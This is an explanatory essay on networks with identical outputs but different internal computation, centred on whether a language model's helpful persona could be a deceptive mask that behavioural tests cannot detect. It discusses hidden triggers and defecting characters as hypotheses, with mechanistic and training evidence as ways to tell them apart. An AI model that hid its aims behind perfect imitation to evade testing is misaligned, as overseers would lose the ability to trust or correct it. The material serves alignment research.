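# Identical input-output behavior with different internal computation in neural networks

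## Two hypotheses about one language model

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends mostly on a large set of numbers that a training procedure adjusts, and only a little on rules that a programmer wrote. Two networks can give the same output for every input but get there by different steps, just as two people can both work out that 12 × 15 is 180, one from memory and the other by adding 120 and 60. The steps often don't matter, but they do when someone wants to know something about a network that its outputs don't determine. One example is the character of a large language model, the kind of network behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

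Suppose a language model has behaved as a helpful and honest assistant in every test so far. Its text may express a benign character that has the aims it appears to have, or a deceptive character with other aims that imitates the benign one so well that every answer is the same. The test results fit both hypotheses. The question is whether facts about the network's internals or how it was developed could favor one of them, and what assumptions that inference would require.

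### What is inside a language model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) formally describes the model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), which assigns a probability to each token that might follow a given sequence of n tokens. To produce a reply, the surrounding software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again on the longer sequence. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different replies. Two language models therefore behave alike when they assign the same probabilities, even if their replies to a particular question differ.

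The network computes these probabilities in stages called layers. It first turns each token into a list of numbers. Roughly, each layer multiplies these numbers by fixed multipliers, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear operation and passes the result to the next layer. The multipliers, called weights, stay the same from one question to the next. The numbers that pass through the layers, called activations, depend on the text the network has just received. A large model has billions of weights, and none of them is labeled.

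Training sets the weights, usually in two phases. In pretraining, an algorithm runs the network on a huge body of human text and repeatedly makes small changes to the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The resulting base model can continue any document plausibly, and it can already serve as a crude assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions an early method in which Anthropic researchers put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, so that the most likely continuation was another helpful reply. In the second phase, fine-tuning (also called "post-training"), developers run the network on dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust the weights to make helpful and accurate replies more probable and harmful ones less so.

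One can describe a trained network as a function or as a process. The function pairs every possible input with the network's output, or its distribution over outputs. The process is the series of steps and intermediate values that lead from input to output. Suppose one network doubles its input and then adds 2, while another adds 1 and then doubles. Given 3, the first computes 6 and then 8, and the second computes 4 and then 8. They return the same output for every number, since 2x + 2 = 2(x + 1), so an observer who sees only inputs and outputs can never tell them apart. An observer who also sees the intermediate value can easily distinguish them, but examining intermediate values takes much more work in a network with billions of unlabelled weights.

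### The network and the character it enacts

When people ask whether "the model" is honest, they may mean the network or the character that seems to be talking. *Simulators* (janus, 2022) argues for distinguishing the two. The essay compares a base model to the laws of physics. Physical law governs every movement of a student's pen during an exam, but we attribute a failing grade to the student's lack of study, not to physics. Similarly, the network is a "simulator" that continues a text, and the people and assistants in the text are "simulacra" with their own knowledge and goals. One network can write both sides of a quarrel. The essay also proposes a "prediction orthogonality thesis", which holds that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goal and any degree of competence up to the limit of the model's own capability. A character's aims are therefore a poor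 guide to the network's aims, if it has any.

In the comments on *Simulators*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agrees with most of its claims about base models but thinks readers went too far in expecting the internal mechanisms to involve simulations. The term "simulator" describes the network's input-output function without specifying the process that computes it.

Shanahan and colleagues describe the same distinction in terms of role-play, and they use a game of twenty questions to show how the model differs from a human player. A human picks an object and sticks to it, but the model need not pick one. It can generate each answer to fit the earlier ones, and if the user asks it to produce the final "reveal" again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. They point out that a model that wrote its choice down in hidden notes would be an exception. They think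 of characters in the same way. At any point in a conversation, the model maintains a distribution of characters that fit the text so far, and each new line narrows it.

Such narrowing never rules out a deceiver who writes exactly what a benign assistant would write. There may therefore be no fact about which of the two characters a base model is playing, just as there was no fact about the object. Shanahan and colleagues are writing about base models, though, and say that they do not know how well this picture applies after fine-tuning.

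According to Marks and colleagues, a network learns during pretraining to simulate many personas, and fine-tuning then selects and refines one of them, "the Assistant", whose traits largely explain how the fine-tuned model behaves. They are unsure how complete this account is, and one of their experiments shows why. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user flips a coin to choose between two tasks, a harmless problem about dice for heads or a script for poisoning a city's water for tails. The text stopped just before the user reported the result. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, while the base model, over many variants of the test, typically gave each outcome a probability of about half. Since the missing word was part of the user's message, either the Assistant's preferences affect the user's lines too, or something besides the Assistant has preferences.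 Marks and colleagues do not think such results settle the question.

They set out a range of possibilities. On the "operating system" view, the network is a neutral engine and any agency belongs to the Assistant. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network is itself an agent with alien goals and uses the Assistant as a mask. Between these views, they consider an actor, a second, human-like persona that plays the Assistant. A faithful actor always plays the part as realistically as possible, whatever its own goals, while an unfaithful one may change the part to serve those goals. The deceptive character in the opening problem is closest to an actor who has been faithful so far but might not remain so.

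Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, offers a way to set aside the question of whether it makes sense to credit any of these things with aims. As quoted in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), a critical essay, he says that a system has a "quasi-belief" that something is so if one can interpret its behavior as that of a believer, and quasi-desires work likewise. Even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the apartment has such states. On Chalmers's view, the user talks with a thread, a chain of processing steps in which each inherits the conversation's history from the last, rather than with the abstract model or the hardware. The critical essay objects that an instruction to play a villain can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs at once, which makes them look more like a prediction about context than a psychology. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of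 artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) goes further than Chalmers and defends the plausibility of the view that characters really do have minds, against the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who holds that characters are projections by the user.

Asking about deception doesn't require settling that dispute, because "aims" can mean quasi-aims throughout. But quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires depend only on behavior, so two characters that would behave identically in every possible situation have the same ones. A deceiver that would behave like the benign assistant in every situation would therefore count as the benign assistant. The two hypotheses differ only if the characters would behave differently in some untried situation, or if character includes whatever produces the behavior.

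### The odds between the two hypotheses

The two hypotheses are benign (B) and masked (M). Under B, the character has the aims that its answers suggest. Under M, a deceptive character imitates the benign one in every output under consideration. It matters a lot whether those are the outputs from every test so far or from every possible input.

Most deceivers would be easier to catch than the masked character. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model playing a dishonest car dealer, who has to lie about a car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about its mileage to a buyer who knows only its age. An investigator who plays both buyers in separate conversations can expose the lies by comparing the answers. This works because the dealer's deception shows up in the text, whereas the masked character, by definition, has told no such lie in any output under consideration.

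Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, defines two hypotheses about a model's alignment (whether it holds to the intended aims) as behaviorally equivalent under a testing procedure if they give the same probability to every set of data the procedure could yield. The theorem assumes that the tests cover finitely many interactions, that a model may react to cues that reveal a test, and that there are two hypotheses that agree on everything in the tests but differ elsewhere. It follows that no test within the procedure can tell the two apart. The probability of a whole conversation is the product of the probabilities of the tester's moves and the model's replies. These probabilities are the same under both hypotheses, so their product is too, and so is the distribution of any score computed from the conversation. The result depends almost entirely on the assumption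 that such a pair of hypotheses exists, and Santos-Grueiro presents it as conditional. If such a pair does exist, running more tests of the same kind will not distinguish the two hypotheses.

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what equal probabilities do to a person's confidence. For evidence E, the rule gives P(M | E) = P(E | M) × P(M) / P(E), and likewise for B. Dividing one equation by the other removes P(E) and leaves the odds form:

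P(M | E) / P(B | E) = (P(E | M) / P(E | B)) × (P(M) / P(B))

The last factor is the odds before considering the evidence. The preceding factor is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is under M than under B. If the evidence is equally probable under both, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 99 that a model's character is deceptive rather than benign, and that a benign character always passes its tests. If a deceptive character would fail each test with probability 0.1, independently of the others, each pass multiplies the odds by 0.9, and after twenty passes they have fallen to about 1 to 814. If a deceptive character would imitate a benign one perfectly, each pass multiplies the odds by 1, so they stay at 1 to 99 however many tests the model passes. Good behavior is therefore evidence against deception in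 general, but not against perfect imitation. When the tests can't distinguish the two characters, the odds still depend on other grounds and need not be even.

To move them, one needs evidence whose probability differs between the hypotheses, and there are three places to look besides the outputs.

Mechanistic evidence comes from a network's weights and activations, including what happens when researchers alter them. Marks and colleagues describe a case where it might help. Developers train a model to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to simulate Alice, who knows the results but pretends not to, or it could learn to switch from Alice to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. The user reads the same denial either way. The first network should show internal signs of the results while it produces the denial, and the second should show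 fewer or none. Someone would still have to decide what this finding means for character, because the network that switches to Bob misleads the user even though no persona lies.

A network's training history records what it learned from, in what order, and which replies the developers rewarded. A training procedure that often produces deceptive characters gives more reason for suspicion than one that rarely does, even if the two resulting models give the same answers.

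Data attribution traces an output to particular training examples by estimating how the output would change if those examples were removed or given more weight. A helpful answer might depend mostly on examples of sincere help, or mostly on stories about machines that pretend to be helpful.

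## When two networks count as behaving the same

Weights, training records and data attribution are worth consulting only when outputs don't settle the question. How often that happens depends on what "the same behavior" covers, because two networks can match on a short list of test questions or on every input anyone could write. Anyone who claims that two networks match should therefore specify which inputs the claim covers and what counts as the same output. Sameness has roughly five grades.

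| Grade | What has to match | What can still differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same answers on a test set | The answer to each question in a fixed list | Answers to all other questions |
| Same answers over a distribution | Answers to questions drawn at random from a stated source | Answers to questions that the source never yields |
| Same output probabilities | The probability of each possible output, for a stated set of inputs | Anything outside that set |
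| Same outputs on all inputs | The output, or its probabilities, for every possible input | The steps inside the network |
| Same response to further training | The outputs on all inputs, both now and after any identical further training | The steps inside the network |

The grades partly overlap, since two models' probabilities can match on ten prompts or on all of them. Two networks are observationally equivalent if their outputs agree on every input in a stated set, and functionally equivalent if they agree on every possible input. Usage varies, though. *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks* (2024) uses "observationally equivalent" to mean that two settings of the weights compute the same function.

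### Two small networks

A common nonlinear operation in neural networks is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Here are two small networks that use it, each with a single number x as input:

A(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

B(x) = 2·ReLU(x) + 1 − ReLU(x + 1)

Network A gives the absolute value of x. So does network B when x is positive, since 2x + 1 − (x + 1) = x. Between −1 and 0, network B's first term is zero and the rest comes to 1 − (x + 1) = −x, which is also the absolute value. Below −1, both ReLU terms are zero, so network B always gives 1, whereas network A gives 2 at x = −2, for example.

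If two networks give different outputs only for inputs below −1, testing them on −1, 0, 1 and 5 won't reveal the difference, and neither will testing them on a million numbers drawn from between −1 and 1. If testers instead draw numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, about 16% fall below −1, so a few dozen tests will almost certainly reveal the difference. If the mean is 5, only about one number in a billion falls below −1, so a million tests probably won't reveal it.

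These networks give one definite output for each input. For a language model, it also matters whether probabilities match. Suppose model P answers a certain question "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1, while model Q has 0.6 and 0.4. If the software always picks the most probable answer, both models always answer "yes". If it draws answers at random, Q answers "no" four times as often as P. A standard measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

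KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(s) × log₂(P(s) / Q(s))

The sum runs over the possible outputs s, and it is zero only if all the probabilities match. Here it is 0.9 × log₂(1.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.25), or about 0.33 bits.

In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) used this measure to compare training runs of Pythia, a family of small open language models. The runs differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. Between about step 256 and step 2,000, the runs grew less alike even though they all kept getting better at predicting text. The larger models' probabilities then slowly converged again, while runs of the smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started. Probabilities for rare words diverged the most. Training on the same text therefore doesn't guarantee the same probabilities,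 though the largest model had only 410 million weights, and the trend toward agreement may well go further in current models.

### What a perfect mask requires

To pass as the benign assistant in the tests so far, a deceptive character needs at most observational equivalence on those tests. It may need less, because testers who see only randomly drawn replies can miss a small difference in probability. If the character gives a harmful reply to some question with probability one in a million, a tester who asks that question a million times still has a 37% chance of never seeing a harmful reply.

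If the mask has to match on every possible input, it needs functional equivalence, which means the same probabilities for every text the model can accept. This is a far stronger condition than matching on only some inputs.

A character that writes sound code for everyone except one particular company resembles network B, which matches network A until x falls below −1. The tests have missed part of its behavior, and one well-chosen prompt would reveal it. If a character would not defect on any input, only the network's internals, or its behavior after somebody changed the weights, could distinguish it from a benign assistant.

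User safety depends only on how a model behaves on the inputs it actually receives. A character that defects only on a text nobody will ever write is not functionally equivalent to one that never defects, but it harms no one. Developers, however, don't know in advance which texts people will write.

### Too many inputs to try

Checking every input is impossible in practice. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, sequences of 100 tokens, which is only about the length of a paragraph. A tester who had run a billion sequences every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10²⁷. Most of the sequences are gibberish, but there are still too many sensible ones to check. Even if only ten tokens could sensibly follow at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ sensible sequences.

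Testing on randomly drawn prompts can support an upper bound on how often two models disagree. Suppose testers draw n prompts at random from a fixed source and the models give the same answer to all of them. If the models disagreed on a fraction p of prompts from that source, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. A million matching answers therefore support a disagreement rate below about three in a million. Across a service's billion such prompts a day, the two models could still differ on about 3,000. The bound applies only to prompts drawn at random from the same source, so it doesn't cover prompts that someone chooses to trigger a hidden behavior.

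### Moore's sealed machines

The mathematician Edward Moore studied a general version of this problem in 1956, using finite-state machines. A finite-state machine is always in one of finitely many states. Each input moves it to a new state according to a fixed rule, and the state determines what an observer sees.

A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare describes a box with two buttons and a light. For an hour, button 0 turns the light off and button 1 turns it on. These results fit a machine with two states, but they also fit a larger machine in which thirty consecutive presses of button 1 lock the light on permanently, if nobody pressed it that many times in a row.

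Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, there are other machines that would give the same results in that experiment but different results in some further one. Fields (2012) explains the proof in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*. The transitions an experimenter has observed could be the machine's complete rule, or part of the rule of a larger machine with states the experiment never reached. The experimenter can therefore establish a minimum number of states, but never a maximum.

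Santos-Grueiro's argument assumes two hypotheses that agree on every test and differ elsewhere. Moore's theorem shows that such pairs always exist if any finite machine is allowed. Like networks A and B, the machines in these pairs differ in some possible experiment, so the theorem doesn't cover a character that wouldn't defect on any input.

Moore also showed that if two machines have at most N states between them and can behave differently at all, some sequence of at most N − 2 presses reveals the difference. The proof sorts all the states into groups by their immediate output, then splits the groups by the outputs after one press, after two, and so on. Once a round splits no group, no later round will either. There are at least two groups at the start, since otherwise no output would ever differ, and at most N at the end, so the splitting stops within N − 2 rounds.

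Finding that sequence can be hard. Lecture slides by the computer scientist Yannakakis give the example of a machine that works like a combination lock, where only one sequence of inputs reaches the final state. With d possible inputs and n states, a tester may have to try all dⁿ⁻¹ combinations, which is about a million for two inputs and 21 states.

Moore's bound adds little for a language model with a maximum input length, because that maximum already limits how long a revealing prompt can be. The main obstacle to finding such a prompt is the number of possible token combinations. If a model misbehaves only after a secret five-token phrase, that phrase is one of about 3 × 10²³ possibilities.

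Unlike Moore's experimenter, who can't open the machine, a language model's developers have its weights, which fully determine how it turns text into probabilities. They still don't know what the model outputs for every input, but they aren't limited to trying inputs and observing the outputs.

### Networks that pass the same tests

Moore's theorem proves that a different machine exists, but it doesn't show that training would produce it. In practice, ordinary training often produces networks that match on the usual tests and differ elsewhere.

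McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. On 9,815 new examples of the same kind as the training data, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Their individual answers matched less closely than their scores, with two copies agreeing on 93.1% of the examples on average. Two networks that are each right 84% of the time could disagree on as many as 32% of examples.

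McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentence pairs that a model gets wrong if it assumes a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On swaps like this, where guessing would score 50%, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the better copies used syntax, while the worse ones treated a sentence much like an unordered bag of words.

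In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in image recognition, medical imaging and the analysis of health records. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many networks with nearly the same risk. The risk of a network f is R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average penalty ℓ, over data like the training data, for answering f(X) when the right answer is Y. If all the training inputs lie above −1, networks A and B both have zero risk when the task is to compute the absolute value, so the data provide no basis for choosing between them.

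D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure. For example, in the familiar failure, a network that diagnoses skin cancer may rely on the ink marks that doctors drew around suspicious spots. Since the marks predict cancer in the training images, one would expect every network trained on those images to rely on them. To detect underspecification, they trained networks that differed only in an arbitrary choice such as the random seed, checked that their ordinary scores matched, and looked for differences in "stress tests". These tests compare subgroups, use data from a new source, or alter an input in a controlled way.

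Some variation between seeds comes from which questions happen to be in the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports results from fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on one task. Across runs, the smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 over the whole distribution. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of its variation reflected real differences between the trained networks. A spread from 0% to 66% is much too wide to be explained by the choice of test questions.

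The pattern persists in newer models. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech-recognition model with 2 billion weights six times, changing only the random seed. On recordings like the training data, the six versions' word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of one another. On recordings from another collection, they spread over 8.57 points, and the version that did best on the familiar recordings did worst. With an 8-billion-weight model, the spreads were 0.06 and 2.66 points. The narrower spread on the other collection may not be due to the model's size, because the team trained only three versions of the larger model, and three results usually span a narrower range than six. Training on a larger and more varied set of speech reduced the seed's effect on most measures but did not remove it.

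Seeds can also affect safety. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model's score on a test of harmful answers ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds after the same fine-tuning.

These models are all much smaller than those behind commercial assistants, which cost far too much to train a hundred times. None of them contained a deliberately hidden behavior. McCoy and colleagues exposed the weak copies with simple sentences because they had guessed which shortcut to look for, but a tester has no such clue when looking for a secret phrase that triggers a hidden behavior.

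### The same network after more training

Two networks that compute the same function can stop doing so after further training. The first term of network A is ReLU(x), which we can rewrite as 10·ReLU(0.1x). The rewritten network gives the same output for every x, but its two weights are 10 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 1. If we train both versions on one example, with input 1 and target 2, a gradient descent step on the squared error with step size 0.01 changes the original weights to 1.01 and 1.01, and the output for x = 1 rises from 1 to about 1.02. The same step changes the rewritten weights to 10.001 and 0.2, and the output rises to about 2.

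Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, proved that such differences of scale can also decide which part of a network learns. Wang's two networks have identical outputs before and after training, but their outputs differ during it. After training, all the neurons (the units that each apply one ReLU) in one network share the learned feature equally, while in the other a single neuron has learned it and the contributions of the rest have shrunk to nothing.

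Language models that score alike can also respond differently to the same training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took a partly trained model with about a billion weights and varied only the last 500 million tokens of its pretraining. One copy got ordinary web text, and another got harmful requests with unsafe draft replies and critiques of those replies. After identical fine-tuning, the two scored within about a point of each other on refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general ability. They then trained both copies on the same examples of preferred and rejected replies, chosen for helpfulness. The web-text copy's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32.2 percentage points and the other's by 24.0. When they instead rewarded correct answers to an arithmetic problem, both copies learned it equally well, but the web-text copy's refusal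 rate fell by 16.9 points and the other's by 6.1.

The copies matched only on test scores, so their outputs may already have differed on other prompts. The effect also nearly disappeared when the same 500 million tokens came after 4 trillion others, which suggests that such a small amount of data would have little effect late in a long pretraining run.

Further training could in principle expose a deceptive character that answers every input exactly as a benign one would, if the training changed the deceptive character's answers differently. But testers would need to know how a benign character responds to that training, and a different response wouldn't by itself reveal a hidden aim, since the two versions of network A respond very differently and neither has any aims.

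## When two computations count as different

Network A still gives the absolute value of a number if we rewrite its first term, ReLU(x), as 10·ReLU(0.1x). With an input of 3, the ReLU in the original version outputs 3, while the one in the rewritten version outputs 0.3, which the network then multiplies by 10. Whether the two versions carry out different computations depends on how finely we describe them. They differ if the description includes the exact internal values, but not if it ignores the scale of those values. Any claim that a benign and a deceptive character involve different computations also depends on the level of description.

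### Three levels of description

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr proposed describing information-processing systems at three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that turn inputs into outputs. The implementational level covers the physical medium, such as neurons or silicon.

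Insertion sort and merge sort return the same output for any list of numbers, but they use different algorithms. Insertion sort takes the numbers one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. Given 5, 2, 4, 1, it builds up 5, then 2 5, then 2 4 5, then 1 2 4 5. Merge sort splits the same list into 5 2 and 4 1, sorts each half to get 2 5 and 1 4, and combines them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers.

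The two methods are the same at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level, since only insertion sort ever produces the list 2 4 5. If a laptop and a card player both use insertion sort, they match at the first two levels and differ at the third.

A language model's input-output function belongs to the computational level, and the chips it runs on belong to the implementational level. The middle level is harder to define. LibreTexts' *Implementing Architectures* uses it to describe the procedure that calculates a particular input-output mapping, but one can describe a network's procedure in more or less detail. A list of every multiplication is one description, and "find the name that came up earlier and copy it" might be another description of the same network. Two networks could fit the shorter description equally well and have no multiplications in common.

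### Same answers or same algorithm

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed, because they wanted to know how people solve problems but could usually observe only the answers. They call two procedures weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm.

Buller's *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* defines strong equivalence more exactly. Two procedures are strongly equivalent if they are weakly equivalent, each intermediate state of one corresponds to exactly one state of the other, and corresponding states occur in the same order. Buller discusses the philosopher Owen Flanagan's example of a computer that returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126 for the inputs 1 to 6. The computer might be computing (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n, or it might be adding (2n − n) to the product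 instead of n. Flanagan was willing to accept both as explanations of the computer's behavior. Buller objects that they are rival hypotheses about which states the computer passes through, since only the second requires it to compute 2n.

This definition can count two networks as equivalent even when they perform different operations. One of the two networks that compute 2x + 2 doubles first, so its only intermediate value is 2x. The other adds first, so its only intermediate value is x + 1. Every value of 2x corresponds to exactly one value of x + 1, and corresponding values lead to the same output, so the two networks count as strongly equivalent. To count them as different, one also has to specify which basic operations each network performs.

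In *Constraining Functional Architecture* (1984), Pylyshyn argues that every algorithm presupposes a functional architecture, which includes the operations a system can perform directly, without carrying out a series of simpler ones. Since nobody knows the mind's architecture in advance, Pylyshyn proposes a test that doesn't require knowing it. Two procedures are "complexity equivalent" if the resources they use, such as time or number of steps, vary with the input in the same way. The total doesn't matter, because a faster machine would shorten any procedure.

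The two sorting methods fail this test. Suppose insertion sort compares each new number with those already in place, starting from the largest. It needs about 250,000 comparisons for 1,000 numbers in random order, but only 999 if they are already in order. Merge sort needs about 8,700 for the random order and 5,000 for the sorted one. An observer could therefore tell the methods apart by timing them, without seeing any of the steps. Passing the test is necessary for strong equivalence, but Pylyshyn doesn't consider it sufficient.

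Pylyshyn also discusses other evidence. People's eye movements and what they say when thinking aloud may reveal the intermediate steps they take in solving a problem. Mistakes can also be informative. Psychologists have explained children's apparently random subtraction errors by working out detailed rules that would produce them. For instance, a child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger will say that 52 − 38 is 26. A basic operation also should not change with what a person believes or wants. If learning a new fact changes how an operation works, the operation probably involves some reasoning and isn't basic.

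All of this evidence relies on further assumptions. Reaction times indicate the number of steps only if more steps take more time, and Pylyshyn warns that people asked to imagine an event may simply reproduce how long they think it would last. Buller points out that two theories that both simulate a person perfectly predict the same errors, so errors can't be used to choose between them. Buller also argues that timing can favor one theory over another only if each type of computational state corresponds to one type of brain state. If the brain could carry out the same step in different ways at different times, the step could take longer on some occasions, and a longer reaction time would not imply more steps.

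Timing can help distinguish computations, but it has limits, as a 1966 experiment by the psychologist Saul Sternberg shows. Subjects briefly saw a list of one to six digits, and two seconds later said whether a particular digit had been on it. They took longer with longer lists, but the digit's position made no difference. This suggests that they scanned the whole list one digit at a time, even after finding a match. *Cognitive Architectures* (Dawson, 2022) uses the experiment to illustrate how psychologists can infer different processes from the same results. For example, people might check all the digits at once, but more slowly when there are more of them.

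Most of these methods are of little use with language models. A standard model runs through the same layers for every token, so the time it takes to produce a token doesn't depend on how hard the question is. Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and they write more for harder questions, but that reasoning is part of the output, and so are the model's mistakes. If a deceptive character matches the benign one in every output, its written reasoning and mistakes match too.

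### One state in two forms, or two states behind one behavior

Two networks can run different algorithms and still have the same character. Many philosophers hold that one mental state can take many physical forms, a thesis known as multiple realizability. Hilary Putnam defended it in 1967 against the view that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. If that view were right, mammals, reptiles and octopuses would all have to be in the same physical and chemical brain state whenever they felt pain, which Putnam thought very unlikely because their brains are so different. In 1974 Jerry Fodor made a similar argument about other sciences. Economists can state laws about money, but coins, dollar bills and checks share no physical property that would let a physicist state the same laws. Buller's worry about timing arises from this possibility, since a mental step with several physical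 forms could take different amounts of time.

Critics replied that many of the alleged cases involve only irrelevant differences. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale (1999) argued that philosophers had described mental states coarsely and brain states finely. An octopus's pain is presumably unlike a person's in many ways, and if one describes pains and brains in equal detail, the mismatch may disappear. Lawrence Shapiro (2000) argued that a steel corkscrew and an aluminum one of the same design are not two realizations of a corkscrew in any interesting sense, since only the metal's rigidity matters. A corkscrew with one lever and one with two wings are a better example, because they pull the cork out in different ways. In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Thomas Polger and Shapiro require the differences to lie in the features that enable both things to do the same job. They conclude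 that real cases are much rarer than philosophers had assumed.

By that standard, the two versions of network A resemble the steel and aluminum corkscrews, while insertion sort and merge sort resemble the lever and the wings. But the masked hypothesis doesn't depend on who is right about multiple realizability. If honesty can take two forms in a network, a model with either form is honest, whereas the hypothesis requires two different mental states that lead to the same behavior.

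In the 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block describes two cases in which different internal states or processes produce the same behavior. In the first, humans meet Martians who behave just like people, but psychologists discover that Martian minds work by very different mechanisms. The difference is like that between a machine that reasons directly in English and one that first translates each sentence into a logical notation. Block thinks it would be chauvinistic to deny that the Martians are intelligent. In the second, someone who is in pain and has ordinary preferences behaves exactly like someone who feels no pain but has an overwhelming desire to appear to be in pain.

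The masked character is a pretender of this second sort. A wish to help people could lead to the same answers as a different aim combined with an overriding wish to look helpful. "The same behavior" has to mean the same words here, because the two characters might be performing different acts. Elsewhere, Block describes movements that would be a throw with one mental cause and a dance to shake off ants with another.

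An unfamiliar mechanism inside a model may therefore be a different way of being honest or a way of pretending to be honest. Its unfamiliarity isn't evidence for either.

### Block's lookup table

Block's paper is best known for its example of a machine that has no mental states. Block argues against the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone might say. He uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than someone else.

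People can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. A large team with enough time could in principle list all the ones in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say at each point. A simple machine then stores the list. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the person replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on.

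The machine can respond sensibly to anything for an hour, so the view Block rejects implies that it is intelligent. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because it only searches a list. He concludes that the capacity to respond sensibly isn't sufficient for intelligence, and that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He calls this second claim psychologism.

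Block argues that a machine that could learn and solve problems would have intelligence of its own. The lookup machine only reflects the intelligence of its programmers, because if it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun and put it on the list. Block also argues that this distinction doesn't give the word "intelligence" a new meaning. He describes a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Anyone who learned of this method would stop regarding the man as a chess genius, so people already accept, in the ordinary sense of the word, that performance can be misleading.

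The machine is also far too big to build. Block roughly estimates that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour-long conversation contains 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the view he opposes is a claim about what intelligence is, so a counterexample only has to be logically possible.

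The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested adding to the definition a condition that the system must respond sensibly without letting the resources it needs explode in this way. Block regards this as a concession to psychologism, since the new condition concerns what happens inside the system. The condition is also hard to set at the right level, because an economical version of the lookup machine might still qualify if a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, while people might not qualify if it has to avoid the explosion altogether.

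*Behaviorism and psychologism* (Ben-Yami, 2005) argues instead that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behavior, not its internal processes. If so, the example does not show that systems with the same behavior can differ in intelligence.

No language model is a lookup table on this scale, because even a trillion weights could not store a separate reply to every paragraph-length input. Block's example is also not enough to support the masked hypothesis, which requires that two characters with different aims could behave alike. The example shows at most that a system with a mind could behave like a system without one.

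In a variant of Block's example, one team of programmers writes the machine's replies by imagining a kind Aunt Bertha, and another team imagines a scheming one who hides her scheming for the whole hour. If both teams choose the same replies, their lists are identical, and nobody could tell the machines apart by opening them. Only a record of the teams' work would show which aunt each had in mind, and that record might be evidence only about the programmers, not the machines. Block holds that if the list had arisen by cosmic accident, the machine would be exactly as unintelligent as before.

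### Trading representation against process

A system's behavior may not show how it works, even when the system does much more than search a list. In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about what happens when people imagine seeing something. Some thought that the mind stores something like a picture, and others that it stores abstract statements, such as "the lamp is to the left of the chair". Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behavior alone could not decide between these views, because a change in the representation can be offset by a change in the process that uses it.

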